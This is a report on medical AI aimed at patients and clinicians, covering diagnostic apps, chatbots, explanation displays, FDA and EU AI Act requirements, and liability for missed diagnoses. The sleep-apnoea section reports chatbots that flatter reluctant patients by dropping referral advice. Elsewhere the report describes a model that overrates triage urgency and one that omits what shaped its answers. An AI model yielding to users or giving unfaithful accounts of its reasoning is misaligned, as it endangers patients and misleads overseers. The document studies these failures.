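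A specialist has usually checked such a report, even if the doctor who ordered the test and knows why has not. With a chatbot, there may be no professional involved at all. The health research organisation KFF found in June 2026 that 29% of patients use AI to find health information, up from 17% two years earlier, according to TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* (2026). In a KFF survey from March, 42% of those who used AI to learn about their health did not follow up with a professional. If both figures describe the same population, about one patient in eight uses AI for health information without following up with a professional. In another survey, of 1,250 insured adults, 15% had acted on medical advice from AI without consulting a doctor first.

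GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) reports on a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which argues that people turn to chatbots because they struggle to get care. Without an unreviewed answer, these people may have no answer for weeks.

Skin apps and image-search tools such as Google Lens suggest a diagnosis from a photograph the user takes at home. They do a similar job to DERM, but without a nurse, a dermoscope or a family doctor who thought the mole looked suspicious. Other programs rewrite a doctor's report in plain language, and patients can paste the report into a chatbot for much the same service. Regulators treat some patient-facing software as a medical device and some as general information.

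### How often a positive result is right

A person who tests herself at home lacks some of the information a doctor would use to interpret the result. Suppose an app tests for a disease with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 1% of its users have the disease. Among 1,000 users, ten have the disease and 990 don't.

| | Have the disease | Don't have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 9 | 99 |
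| Negative result | 1 | 891 |

The app gives 108 people a positive result, and nine of them have the disease, so a positive result is right about 8% of the time. A user who knows only that the app is "90% accurate" could easily think her chance of having the disease is 90%. Negative results are much more reliable, since only one of the 892 is wrong.

A positive result from the same app would be far more likely to be right in a clinic where doctors had already picked out the suspicious cases. If 20% of 1,000 patients had the disease, the app would correctly flag 180 and raise 80 false alarms. Its positive results would then be right 69% of the time, although the screen would look the same in both settings.

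An explanation of the individual result doesn't solve this problem. If the app points to an irregular border, it may well be right, but many of the 99 false alarms could have irregular borders too. It would help the user more to read that about eight in 100 people like her who get this result have the disease. A developer could give that figure without explaining how the model works, because it comes from validation and from knowing who uses the app.

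### Needless visits, worry and delay

False alarms from an app can lead to unnecessary appointments. In a 2023 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Smak Gregoor and colleagues studied a skin cancer app that a Dutch insurer had offered to its customers. They compared the insurance claims of 18,960 users with those of 56,880 similar customers who didn't use it. Users were more likely to have claims for cancerous or precancerous skin lesions (6.0% against 4.6%) and for harmless moles and growths (5.9% against 1.7%). Per 1,000 users, that is 14 extra people with a cancer or precancer and 42 with something harmless. The app may not have caused all of the difference, because people who already have a worrying mole are more likely to download it.

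Results in portals seem to worry fewer people than doctors might expect. In 2023, Steitz and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*) surveyed 8,139 people who had viewed results through portals at four American academic medical centres. Almost 96% preferred to get results immediately, and the share was nearly as high among people whose results were abnormal. Among people with abnormal results, 16.5% reported increased worry, compared with 5.0% of those with normal results. Only about 19% of those invited answered the survey, and people who had a terrible experience may have been more or less likely to reply. A low average level of worry is also little guide to how a patient feels when she reads about her own cancer alone.

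A falsely reassuring answer can delay care, and a chatbot may give one simply because the user wants it. Mediafax's *AI îi face pe plac pacientului* describes a British study presented at the European Respiratory Society's 2026 congress. Researchers invented seven patients with signs of obstructive sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and held 700 conversations with five free chatbots. Each patient had two versions with the same medical facts. One accepted the advice to see a doctor, and the other played down the symptoms and refused tests.

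The chatbots kept to the correct advice in all 350 conversations with the cooperative version of the patient, but in only 225 of the 350 with the reluctant version. When the reluctant patient had already fallen asleep at the wheel, the chatbots kept recommending an assessment only 32% of the time. In many conversations with reluctant patients, they replaced the referral with lifestyle tips. The chatbots had recognised the problem at the start, so a single-question test would have missed this failure.

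Chatbots can also be too cautious. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports how *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026)

 graded OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 112 written cases, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. The model recognised all 28 emergencies but judged only 20 of the other 84 cases correctly, and on average it rated cases as more urgent than they were. People who follow such advice will be safe in an emergency but may go to hospital when an ordinary appointment would do. The way researchers set up these tests also affects the failure rate, as *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues.

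Software made for this purpose can do better. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which an AI symptom checker made patients less uncertain and led them to use health services more appropriately.

### How lay people judged moles

The experiment by Xu and colleagues that tested family doctors also included 623 people with no medical background. Each judged, with and without software, which of 12 photographs showed melanomas and which showed harmless moles; there were six of each. The researchers chose the pictures so that the software was always right about ten and wrong about two. As in the doctors' experiment, participants saw the prediction either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation.

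Accuracy rose from 69.7% without the software to 75.8% with it. Someone who copied every prediction would have scored 83.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, as accuracy on harmless moles rose by about 11 percentage points. Half of the pictures were melanomas, so accuracy on those can have risen by only about one point, which means the software hardly helped people find cancers.

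The table shows how accuracy changed with each display, in percentage points.

| Display | Software right | Software wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped participants most when the software was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Participants seem to have treated explanations as reasons to agree with the software. If explanations had helped them check it, their accuracy would have fallen less when the software was wrong.

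Written reasons still gave the best average accuracy, because the software was usually right. In 1,000 judgements, it would be right 833 times and wrong 167 times. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding written reasons would produce about 40 more correct answers when the software was right and about 11 fewer when it was wrong. A developer who looked only at the average would choose written reasons. But some of those 11 judgements could involve a melanoma that the software called harmless, and the person would have been persuaded not to see a doctor.

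The evidence for this extra harm is statistically significant but not overwhelming. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimate that written reasons lowered accuracy by an additional 4.8 points when the software was wrong (confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). The displays did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

Participants were also poor judges of the explanations. Three dermatologists had rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the software was right, written reasons helped lay people more than heat maps and similar pictures did, and this advantage was most noticeable among the explanations that the dermatologists rated poorly. Zewe adds that people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, and that written reasons made people more confident in wrong answers.

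In one case, the software wrongly classified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma. The written explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a recognised warning sign. A lay person could look at the picture and agree, without knowing that harmless moles can be lopsided too. The family doctors had more medical knowledge for checking such an explanation.

These results seriously weaken the claim that an explanation lets patients understand a result and object to it, but they don't rule out every kind of explanation. The woman with the mole could dispute a score that rested on a dark ring because she knew the nurse had drawn it. She could also correct a wrong age or a missing illness in her record. She doesn't have that kind of knowledge about pigment patterns. Patients may therefore do better with a list of the facts about them that the software used than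 with an interpretation of medical signs, though Xu and colleagues did not test such a list.

A patient who believes a wrong explanation also makes the next appointment harder. Columbia DBMI points out that the doctor then has to find the real diagnosis and talk the patient out of the false one. Xu wants health software to tell people plainly when they shouldn't rely on its answer and help them prepare questions for a doctor instead of giving a conclusion.

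### Chatbots with real users

In the mole experiment, everyone saw the same photographs and predictions, but a chatbot's answer also depends on what the user types. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK and ten medical scenarios, involving conditions such as anaemia and gallstones. Participants had to identify a relevant condition and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three language models or any source they liked, such as a search engine.

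The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when they received the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases on average, compared with fewer than 44.2% for people using them. On both measures, people with a model did no better than people without one.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that participants often gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Someone who doesn't know that a symptom matters has no reason to mention it, but a doctor would ask about it. An explanation based on incomplete information can make sense and still be wrong.

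The three models were GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3 from Meta and Command R+ from Cohere. All came out in spring 2024, nearly two years before the study appeared in February 2026. Companies have since replaced them with much more capable models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. But the gap between how the models performed alone and with users still supports Bean and colleagues' main recommendation to test such systems with real people before offering them to the public.

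Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) describes a study by Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center of AMIE, a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and history and suggests possible diagnoses. Between April and November 2025, patients in Boston who had already booked an urgent primary care appointment chatted with AMIE from home up to five days beforehand. Of 114 participants, 98 completed both the chat and the appointment. The diagnosis doctors eventually settled on was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases and among its first seven in 90%.

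A doctor watched all 98 chatbot conversations live and could interrupt them. None needed stopping for safety, but TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that supervisors flagged one invented statement and clarified clinical points in five cases. Having no stops in 98 conversations is still consistent with up to about 3% of conversations needing one, which would affect many people if a chatbot had millions of users. The clinic had also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and psychiatric complaints.

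One supervisor judged that AMIE had caused slight harm by listing lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, as a possible diagnosis, because this might have frightened the patient. Such a list is useful to a doctor, who expects most of the diagnoses on it to be wrong, but a patient may notice only the cancer.

### Which explanations patients prefer

Patients and doctors want slightly different explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a November news article, summarises a study that used clinical scenarios and people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patients' stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the result. Satisfaction is a limited measure because people can be satisfied with an explanation that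 misleads them.

The format of an explanation may matter more than its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) reports experiments in which members of the public and medical students saw explanations of predictions from QCancer, a program that estimates cancer risk. Some participants saw charts of Shapley values, and others saw a simpler method, either as a chart or as text. People felt they understood the simpler method better and trusted it more, but when the researchers took format into account, only the text version scored higher than the Shapley charts. People therefore seem to prefer text, which was also the format that misled people most in the mole experiment.

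Plain-language versions of doctors' reports have had more encouraging results, probably because the software only has to restate a professional's conclusions. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 54 people compared AI-written explanations of medical notes with the originals. They preferred the AI version in 70% of ratings and answered 98.1% of factual questions correctly. In *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Xi, 2026), patients who received plain-language AI summaries before their consultations also reported better interactions.

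Bozer and Pekçevik (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Explaining Radiology Reports*, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot to explain 100 scan reports. Two radiologists gave the explanations an average of 1.97 out of 2 for medical correctness and only 0.07 out of 2 for their potential to cause anxiety. No patients took part, so the anxiety score is the radiologists' guess about how patients would react. The scale also counted urgent advice to see a doctor as a source of anxiety, though a patient with a dangerous finding may need that advice.

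People also tend to trust results that agree with what they already think. *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* (Rai, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 80 adolescents, caregivers, clinicians and developers about software that infers mental states from phones and wearable devices. Seven of the 20 adolescents said they would trust a result that matched their own beliefs and experience. Only two mentioned seeing which information had contributed to the result. A person who is sure that a mole is harmless may therefore accept a reassuring explanation without much thought, even though an error would be most dangerous in that case.

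When people have to choose, they may choose accuracy over explanations. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries (groups of ordinary people who hear evidence and deliberate) that generally favoured accuracy in medical cases. It contrasts them with a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, though nobody had asked them whether they would accept less accuracy in return.

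### Review first or immediate access

Doctors who want to review results first can cite most of this evidence. They know how likely the disease was before the test, can ask about what the patient left out, and can arrange the next step in the same conversation. Most importantly, they are better able than patients to recognise when a persuasive explanation supports a wrong answer.

But waiting for a clinician's review also has drawbacks. A patient who knows her biopsy result exists will worry while she waits for it, and a busy doctor can overlook an abnormal report that the patient would have noticed. Reading the result early gives her time to prepare questions. And many people think a hospital has no right to keep information about a patient's own body from her.

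Patients seem to want to see results early and still have a doctor decide what to do about them. Nearly all of the portal users in the 2023 survey wanted their results immediately. HealthDay's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026), which covers a survey of 5,330 adults, reports that only 9% of American patients would want AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review, but 56% would be comfortable if a doctor could overrule the decisions. For software that reads scans, the figures were 13% without a doctor and 53% with one who could override it.

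Some states delay the release of sensitive results. Kentucky introduced a 72-hour wait in 2023 for reports likely to show cancer and for certain genetic results. A similar Texas law, in effect since September 2025, bars electronic release until the third day after such a result is final. California restricts electronic release of some results, including certain cancer findings, until a health professional has discussed them with the patient. The federal rule allows these delays because it doesn't count practices required by law as information blocking.

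A fixed delay gives the doctor time to call but doesn't require her to. If she hasn't called by the third day, the patient still reads the report alone. California's approach guarantees a conversation but can leave the patient waiting longer if nobody arranges one. Hospitals could also ask patients before the test whether they want the result immediately or from a doctor, which would suit both the large majority in the portal survey and the minority who would rather wait.

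Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has applied to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. Each message must include a notice that AI produced it and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed it first.

AB 3030 waives the AI disclosure when a professional reviews the message, so the exemption's value depends on how carefully the professional reads. A doctor who approves 50 fluent drafts at the end of a shift can easily miss a wrong one, and the patient will receive it without being told that AI wrote it. The law also doesn't require the message to explain how the software reached a result or how often the software is wrong. It applies only to health care providers, so it doesn't cover a patient who pastes her scan report into a chatbot at home.

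## What do medical regulators require a system to show?

In both the United States and the European Union, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. A chatbot that a patient uses at home to interpret her scan report may count as one. American law exempts some software from device regulation if it shows a professional the basis for its advice. European law has no such exemption, and from 2028 it is due to require the makers of most diagnostic software to help hospitals interpret the results.

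### The American exemption

In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. Software qualifies only if its maker intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
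- It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely mainly on them when she decides about an individual patient.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, updated its interpretation of these criteria in January 2026. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is guidance, so it isn't binding, but it shows developers which products the agency intends to regulate.

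Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its input. A program that reads a radiologist's written report of a suspicious breast lesion is using medical information, but one that finds the lesion in the mammogram is analysing an image, so it remains a device. Similarly, a single laboratory glucose result is medical information, while a stream of readings from a glucose sensor is a pattern.

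For the criterion on independent review, the FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, which professionals should use it and on which patients. They should list the medical information it needs and explain how to obtain it, why it matters and what quality it must be. They should also describe in plain language the general approach (such as an expert panel or machine learning), the data behind it and the studies that validated it, so that doctors can judge whether their patients resemble the people in the data.

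A developer could put all of that in a manual, but the remaining recommendation concerns the individual patient. The software should show the relevant facts about the patient, along with anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the data. The FDA adds that doctors benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient. In one of its examples, a program lists treatments for kidney failure, shows how the patient's details match the conditions in a guideline, and reports any expected information that is missing from the record.

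In another example, a program analyzes a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, and suggests follow-up options to her doctor. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and published a summary of its performance. The FDA would still regulate it as a device, for three reasons. The doctor can't tell which information from the record the program uses. The doctor also doesn't know whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, or how the cases varied by clinic, breast density and ethnicity. Finally, the doctor doesn't know which variables most influenced the recommendation.

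So a developer who wants the exemption has to explain individual results, at least to some extent. But the FDA sets no test for whether an explanation reflects how the system reached its result. A program that matches patients to a guideline can show the rule it applied, whereas a language model can cite a real guideline that had little to do with its answer. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's tests, GPT-5.4 often left out what had influenced its answer. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA doesn't address how generative products such as chatbots for clinicians could meet the criteria.

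### Why urgent uses fail

In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions can't meet the review criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for the advice. The agency also expects automation bias to get worse when people have to act quickly. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, therefore counts as a medical device even if it lists every reading that set it off.

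The timescale of a prediction can decide whether a program is exempt. One of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against this program, but it would if the program predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA has not defined "time-critical", as Covington notes, so developers have to guess about cases that fall between these two.

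Treating urgent uses more strictly is reasonable, but the experiments with doctors suggest that having enough time doesn't prevent them from following wrong advice. The radiologists in Spitzer's study had no time limit, yet they still followed some of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses after reading its reasoning. The exemption assumes, on weak evidence, that a doctor who can review the basis for advice will do so and will notice when the advice is wrong.

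### What changed from 2022

Under the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, developers seemed to need to offer a list of options even when only one made clinical sense, according to Covington. The FDA still reads the law that way, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may suggest one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. MYCIN did something similar in the 1970s and could also print its rules, though treating a serious infection might be too urgent for it to qualify today.

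The FDA still treats software for urgent decisions as a device, and what has changed is mostly its legal reasoning. In 2022 it relied on the criterion on recommendations, and critics objected that Congress had put no time limit there. It now reasons that nobody has time to review the advice. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) pointed out that the version of 6 January still contained a trace of the old reasoning, perhaps by oversight. The FDA deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions on 29 January.

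A change in wording may matter more for black-box models. According to the National Law Review, the 2022 guidance called for a description of the software's logic or methods. The new version calls for a summary of the general approach, which could include the logic or methods but apparently doesn't have to. A developer who can't explain how a neural network reaches its results can still identify it as a neural network and describe how it was trained and tested. In the mammogram example, this isn't enough by itself, because the doctor must also learn which variables mattered for her patient.

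### A guideline matcher, a mole classifier and a symptom checker

The table applies the criteria to three products. The symptom checker in it works only from answers that patients type.

| Criterion | Guideline matcher for doctors | Mole classifier | Symptom checker for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses no images or signals | Meets it | Fails | Meets it |
| Uses medical information | Meets it | Fails | Meets it |
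| Gives recommendations to a professional | Meets it | Fails, because it gives a specific diagnosis | Fails, because it advises patients |
| Lets a professional review the basis | Meets it if it shows how the patient fits the guideline | Cannot make up for the other failures | Cannot make up for advising patients |

A guideline matcher reads the diagnoses and test results in a patient's record and lists the treatments that current guidelines suggest for a condition such as high blood pressure. Its developer can avoid device regulation by having it name the guideline, show which facts about the patient met which criteria, and report what patient information was missing.

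No explanation could exempt the mole classifier from regulation as a device. The FDA's closest example is a program that calculates a lesion's fractal dimension, a mathematical measure of how irregular its shape is, to help decide whether the lesion is malignant. The FDA treats that program as a device even though a person could follow its calculation far more easily than a neural network's. Replacing "melanoma, 83%" with a ranked list of possible diagnoses wouldn't avoid regulation either, because the agency also treats software that produces such a list from an image as a device.

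The symptom checker is also a device, even if it explains its advice clearly, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. The mole experiment supports this rule, because written reasons misled lay people when the software was wrong.

Under its separate policy on mobile apps, the FDA has long chosen not to actively regulate some simple symptom checkers, such as programs that compare symptoms with a checklist and advise when to see a doctor. A patient may therefore be using a symptom checker that is legally a device but that no regulator has examined. Covington says that the 2026 guidance leaves the boundary between these programs and regulated software for patients unclear, and that the FDA planned to revise its mobile app policy.

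### What the FDA asks of a device

The FDA mainly looks at whether software that counts as a medical device is safe and works for its stated purpose. Many companies gain clearance by showing that their product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. If there is no similar product, the FDA can authorise a new type of device and set conditions that later products of that type must also meet.

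The agency did this when it authorised IDx-DR, the software that screens for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor. Its conditions require developers to describe the algorithm to the agency and to measure sensitivity, specificity and how often positive and negative results are right. Developers must also test how much the results vary with the operator and the camera, and provide a training programme for the people who take the photographs. The labelling must report the software's performance with confidence intervals, describe the patients and clinics in the study, and warn users not to rely on the software for other diseases. The conditions do not require an explanation for each patient's referral.

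In June 2024 the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and the UK published transparency principles for machine-learning devices. Under these principles, users should receive suitable information about a device's purpose, development and performance, and about its logic "when available". Draft guidance that the FDA issued in January 2025 recommends describing an AI device's inputs, outputs, performance and limitations in its labelling, and suggests that developers could use a model card, a short standard summary of a model. The FDA thus encourages developers to explain how a device reaches its results, but has no general rule that a device must explain each one.

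The FDA therefore wants patient-specific reasons from software it doesn't review, but asks for evidence of accuracy when it does review the software. This makes some sense, because a doctor who can check a recommendation against a published guideline needs less regulatory protection. But exempt software can reach a clinic without the FDA having looked at its error rate. The developer is supposed to describe the validation studies to the doctor, who has to assess them herself.

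### What Articles 13 and 14 require in Europe

Most duties in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, apply to high-risk systems. MDCG (2025), guidance from a group of European device regulators and the EU's AI Board, explains when medical software counts as high-risk. The software must be a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law must require an outside inspection body to assess it. These conditions cover devices in class IIa and above, but exclude most devices in class I, the lowest class, and those that a hospital makes for its own use under certain conditions. Software that informs a diagnosis normally belongs in class IIa or higher, so a mole classifier sold in the EU would be high-risk.

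*Article 13*, in the European Commission's current text, requires the maker to design a system so that the organisations that use it, which the Act calls deployers, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The maker's instructions to them must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. When appropriate, the instructions must also describe the data and report how well the system works for particular groups of people. A maker that knew surgical ink caused false alarms would have to warn hospitals.

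Two further items in the article come closest to requiring explanation. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and must give deployers information that helps them interpret that output. But both items apply only "where applicable". The natural reading is that a maker has to describe an explanation module only if it has built one.

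The general duty to make the output interpretable is broader and has at least two plausible readings. On the less demanding one, the maker could meet it with general information about the scores, without explaining any single result. For example, a hospital could interpret "melanoma, 83%" much better if the instructions said that the score was calculated as if half of all lesions were melanomas, far more than its doctors see. On the more demanding reading, a dermatologist can't interpret the 83% unless she knows whether it came from the mole or the pen marks. Article 13 requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", which allows both readings but fits the less demanding one better, because it doesn't mention reasons for each result.

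*Article 14*, from the same European Commission text, covers human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly given the tools and methods available, and override or stop it.

The power to override a result is the best argument for reading these articles as requiring explanations of individual results. A dermatologist can ignore the 83%, but if the system gives no other information about this mole, she can only compare the score with her own diagnosis. Outlining the area that raised the score would give her something to check. But Article 14 doesn't require makers to show that such tools help people catch errors, and a doctor who is aware of automation bias may still be swayed by it. How carefully she checks also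 depends on the display, which the maker controls, and on how many cases she has to review in an hour, which the hospital decides.

Article 14 doesn't clearly rule out autonomous diagnosis. For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, it requires two competent people to confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. It has no such rule for medical results. A hospital might therefore be able to oversee a screening program by monitoring its error rates and stopping it when something goes wrong, without a person reviewing every patient.

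The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) reads the AI Act more strictly. It says that transparency and explainability are binding obligations for high-risk medical AI, and that makers must ensure deployers can understand the logic, limitations and behaviour of the AI in a device. This reading isn't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Makers could meet even the group's wording with a good general account of how the software works and some help in reading its output.

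Articles 13 and 14 of the Act concern what the hospital and its staff need. For patients, the relevant provision is Article 86, which gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision. Complying with Articles 13 and 14 doesn't settle who is liable if the software harms someone.

### Two laws for one device

EU medical device law already applies to diagnostic software. It requires makers to provide clinical evidence, manage risks, and tell users what the device is for, how it works and where its limits are. MDCG explains that the AI Act adds to these duties because device law doesn't explicitly address risks specific to AI. A maker can cover both laws in one set of technical documents, and the inspection body checks the AI requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment.

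The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those that help authorities decide who gets public benefits, and from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, to AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

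Many products will be able to avoid the duties for longer than that. Under the European Union's transitional rules, a system on sale before the relevant date has to comply only if its maker later makes significant changes to its design. If a mole classifier went on sale in July 2028, its maker could keep selling the same model to private clinics for years without meeting either article. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. Whether a public hospital counts as a public authority may depend on how a country organises its health service.

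The same regulation also lets the European Commission reduce specific requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, that overlap with product law such as the device rules. The product law must already give equal or better protection, and the overall level of protection can't fall. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties reach medical devices. It could plausibly find overlap in the instructions for use, since device law already requires makers to describe a product's purpose and limitations. An equivalent for the provision on automation bias would be harder to find.

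According to MedTech Europe, a device industry group, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into the laws for each type of product, while the governments in the Council wanted to keep them alongside those laws. The final regulation exempted machinery from the AI Act's main requirements but left medical devices under them. In exchange, the Commission must add matching AI rules to machinery law by August 2028.

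In December 2025, the Commission proposed a separate revision of device law that would remove medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission specifically applied some of them (Simmons & Simmons, *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expects this revision to reconcile the two sets of rules. Parliament was aiming to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the European Union. A company now designing a mole classifier for sale in late 2028 may therefore not know whether Articles 13 and 14 will apply when it has to decide whether to build an explanation module.

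## Who answers for a wrong diagnosis, and does an explanation change that?

Even if no regulator requires an explanation, a hospital or software maker may want one on file in case a patient sues. In a hypothetical case, a man has a CT scan of his chest, and diagnostic software labels it clear. The radiologist looks at the scan, agrees and signs the report. A year later the man has lung cancer, and a faint spot on the old scan shows where the tumour was growing.

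He could sue the radiologist, the hospital or the company that made the software. The table shows what he would have to prove against each, and what an explanation recorded on the day of the scan might add.

| Defendant | What the patient must prove | What a recorded explanation might add |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | She took less care than a competent radiologist would have, and this harmed him | Whether the software drew her attention to the spot |
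| Hospital | Its staff were negligent, or it chose, tested or ran the software carelessly, and this harmed him | Signs of a repeated fault that someone should have noticed |
| Manufacturer (under new EU rules) | The software was defective, and the defect harmed him | Signs that the software relied on something irrelevant |

### What counts as negligence

Claims against doctors usually depend on negligence. According to *High-reward, high-risk technologies?*, patients in many countries must prove that the doctor was at fault, that they suffered harm, and that the fault directly caused the harm. Doctors usually owe their patients reasonable care, not a correct result, so missing a cancer isn't automatically a fault. The court compares the doctor's conduct with the standard of care, which is what a reasonably diligent doctor would have done in the same circumstances.

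Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that courts rely on medical experts to answer that question, but in different ways. In the United States, each side hires its own experts and a lay jury usually decides which of them to believe. In Germany, the court appoints an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

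An expert who knows where the tumour grew will find the spot on the old scan in seconds. It would be fairer to mix that scan in with others and give them all to several radiologists who know nothing about the case. If most of them miss the spot, the patient will struggle to show that the first radiologist was careless.

Even a careless radiologist may not be liable if the delay made too little difference. Suppose treatment at the time of the scan would have cured 40% of patients like this man, and treatment a year later cures 20%. A court that asks whether earlier treatment would probably have cured him has to answer no, because 40% is less than half. Some courts instead compensate the patient for the lost chance. Either way, the evidence comes from cancer statistics, and an explanation of the software's result doesn't change it.

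An explanation is more relevant to whether the radiologist was careless, but software that calls a scan clear often marks nothing on it. Suppose the software detected the spot, took it for a blood vessel and put the chance of cancer at 4%, below the 10% at which it alerts the radiologist. If this explanation was on her screen, it helps the patient's case, because the radiologist knew where to look. If it was in a log she never saw, it helps the radiologist's defence, and the patient's lawyer will want to know who chose the 10% threshold.

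The hospital usually answers for the negligence of staff it employs. It can also be negligent itself, for instance by using software that nobody had tested on patients like its own, or by giving radiologists too little time. The explanation of one scan reveals little about the hospital's own negligence. But hundreds of explanations on file in which the software mistook small tumours for blood vessels could be strong evidence against the hospital if nobody had looked at them.

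### Following the software or overruling it

A patient can blame a radiologist for a wrong diagnosis whether she followed the software or overruled it. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that when software only assists, most legal experts hold the professional responsible for the final decision. But as software improves, using it may become part of the standard of care. A doctor could then be negligent for ignoring a tool that would have prevented her mistake.

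Courts have decided few such cases, so researchers have asked people to imagine deciding one. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment of this kind with 2,000 American adults recruited in 2020. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated it in 2023 and 2024 with lay people in the United States and Germany, and added German doctors in the role of medical experts. Their analysis covered 2,808 people.

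Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after a dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's software had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table gives the average ratings.

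| What the doctor did | American lay people | German lay people | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give a nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give a nonstandard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who went against both the software and normal practice by rejecting the standard dose. When the software recommended a nonstandard dose, they considered accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. Every average rating was above 4, the middle of the scale, so people considered even the lowest-rated decision more reasonable than not. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that fear of being sued need not stop doctors from following AI advice.

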